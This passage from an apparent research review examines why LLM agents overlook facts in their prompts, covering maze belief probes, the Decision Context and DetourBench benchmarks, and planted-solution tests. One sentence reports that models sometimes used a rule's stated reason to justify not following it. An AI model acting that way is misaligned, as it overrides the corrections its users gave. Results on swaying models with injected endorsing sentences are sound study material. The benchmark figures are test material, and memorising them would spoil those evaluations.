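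belief–action gap = expected value of the best move, given the decoded belief − expected value of the chosen move, given the same belief

If the decoded belief makes going up worth 0.9 and going left worth 0.4, an agent that goes left has a gap of 0.5. The average gap was 0.467 when the model had to move at once and 0.268 after it had reasoned. The decoded beliefs became less precise as the model reasoned, so the improvement didn't come from better knowledge of the maze.

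These figures depend on a weak estimate of what the model values. The estimate predicted only 29.2% of moves before reasoning and 45.2% afterwards, while guessing randomly among the four directions would predict 25%. The first gap is especially hard to interpret.

Questioning the model directly gives more convincing evidence. The researchers interrupted its reasoning, recorded which move it favoured and asked it six questions about the maze. It switched from a best move to a worse one 161 times, and in 66 of these it answered all six questions correctly both before and after the switch. Only 14 of all 682 changes of preference came with a change in whether an answer was correct.

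The text the model had just written mattered much more. Adding a sentence that endorsed its second-favourite move made it switch every time if it gave its eventual choice a probability below 70%, and 62.5% of the time if that probability was 95% or above. An unrelated sentence changed the preferred move in 9.6% of cases. An accurate map in the prompt evidently offers limited protection against a confident but wrong sentence next to the decision.

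### Stored rules and stored descriptions

Some agents keep notes from earlier sessions and add them to later prompts. *Decision Context* (Vahdat and Vaezipoor, 2026) tests whether an agent applies a user's past corrections to a new case. In a typical scenario, the user corrects the agent's work on one company, and the agent later has to apply the same preference to another company. The benchmark has 71 scenarios in financial analysis and customer support.

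Claude Opus 4.7 reached 55% compliance when given excerpts from the old conversations. It reached 95% with a system that turned the corrections into direct commands, which added about a tenth as much text. Five other models, including GPT-5.5, scored between 93% and 97% with the commands. Vahdat and Vaezipoor conclude that agents follow commands more consistently than descriptions of past corrections.

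The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the note's form, because the better system also learned from failed tool calls, resolved conflicts between users and delivered each rule at the point where it applied. Some of the 40-point gain must come from these changes. For example, scores rose from 10% to 90% on scenarios that required learning from the agent's own mistakes, where the old conversations often contained no correction to follow.

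Another of their tests kept the original conversation in the prompt. On 54 scenarios, agents complied 69% of the time with the conversation alone and 90% with the rules added. This is closer to a test of overlooked facts, but the rules also repeat the corrections and contain lessons that the user never stated. A test of wording alone would have to compare "The user corrected the agent for omitting the currency" with "Always include the currency" at the same place in the prompt.

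A command also tells the agent what to do, much like the rule for weighing evidence that raised the swap effect in Qwen models. When the researchers added a one-sentence reason to each rule, compliance stayed flat or fell slightly. They report that the models sometimes used the reason to justify not following the rule.

### Distance, format, unexpectedness and habit

These experiments suggest four reasons why an agent might fail to use a fact in its prompt, and most of them mix several together.

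| Possible cause | Closest test | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | Gamage's rules in growing prompts | Tests rules about format, not facts needed for a decision |
| Format | *DetourBench*'s removal of one sentence | Some agents may never have reached the link |
| Unexpectedness | Engländer and colleagues' file names | Changes the name, but the solution is still a surprise |
| Habit | Liu and colleagues' task swap | Uses fine-tuned open models |

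Jiang and colleagues attribute overlooked facts to distance and awkward formats, but they inferred this from failed runs without varying either. An experiment on distance would have to show an agent the same fact at step 2 or step 20 and keep everything else the same. In the maze and AppWorld help text examples, agents ignored facts they had only just read, so distance can't explain every case.

The cleanest test of format is in *DetourBench* (2026), where agents could open a view of the data as it stood at a particular time. The link to this view was available with both versions of the prompt, but only one version had a sentence naming the view. Removing that sentence cut use of the view by 63 percentage points and success by 41, across 960 runs with four models. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) cites earlier findings that agents miss faulty tool results more often when no error message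 appears. Explicit wording doesn't always help, though, as the example of the file with the very long name shows.

Unexpectedness is the explanation with the weakest evidence, although Engländer and colleagues favour it. They never compared the planted solution with an equally useful file that the agent had reason to expect. Their results could also reflect habit. Command A trained on AppWorld tasks solved more of them in a single run than the same model trained on a broader set (44.2% against 34.5%), but it called the solution less often (3.7% against 6.3%). It may have learned a routine that worked well enough without further exploration.

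The planted-solution tests used older models, gpt-oss-120b (from 2025) and GLM-4.7, and nobody appears to have published a repeat with newer ones. GPT-5.6-Sol acted on "xxxx", which shows that newer models can still continue in the direction a task was already going, and *DetourBench* found its large effect in models that included Qwen3.6-Plus and GLM-5.2. Neither result shows whether a newer agent would open solution.sh. The gains from extra reasoning suggest that it might do so more often, but in AppWorld gpt-oss-120b's interaction rate was only 0.5% even at high reasoning effort.
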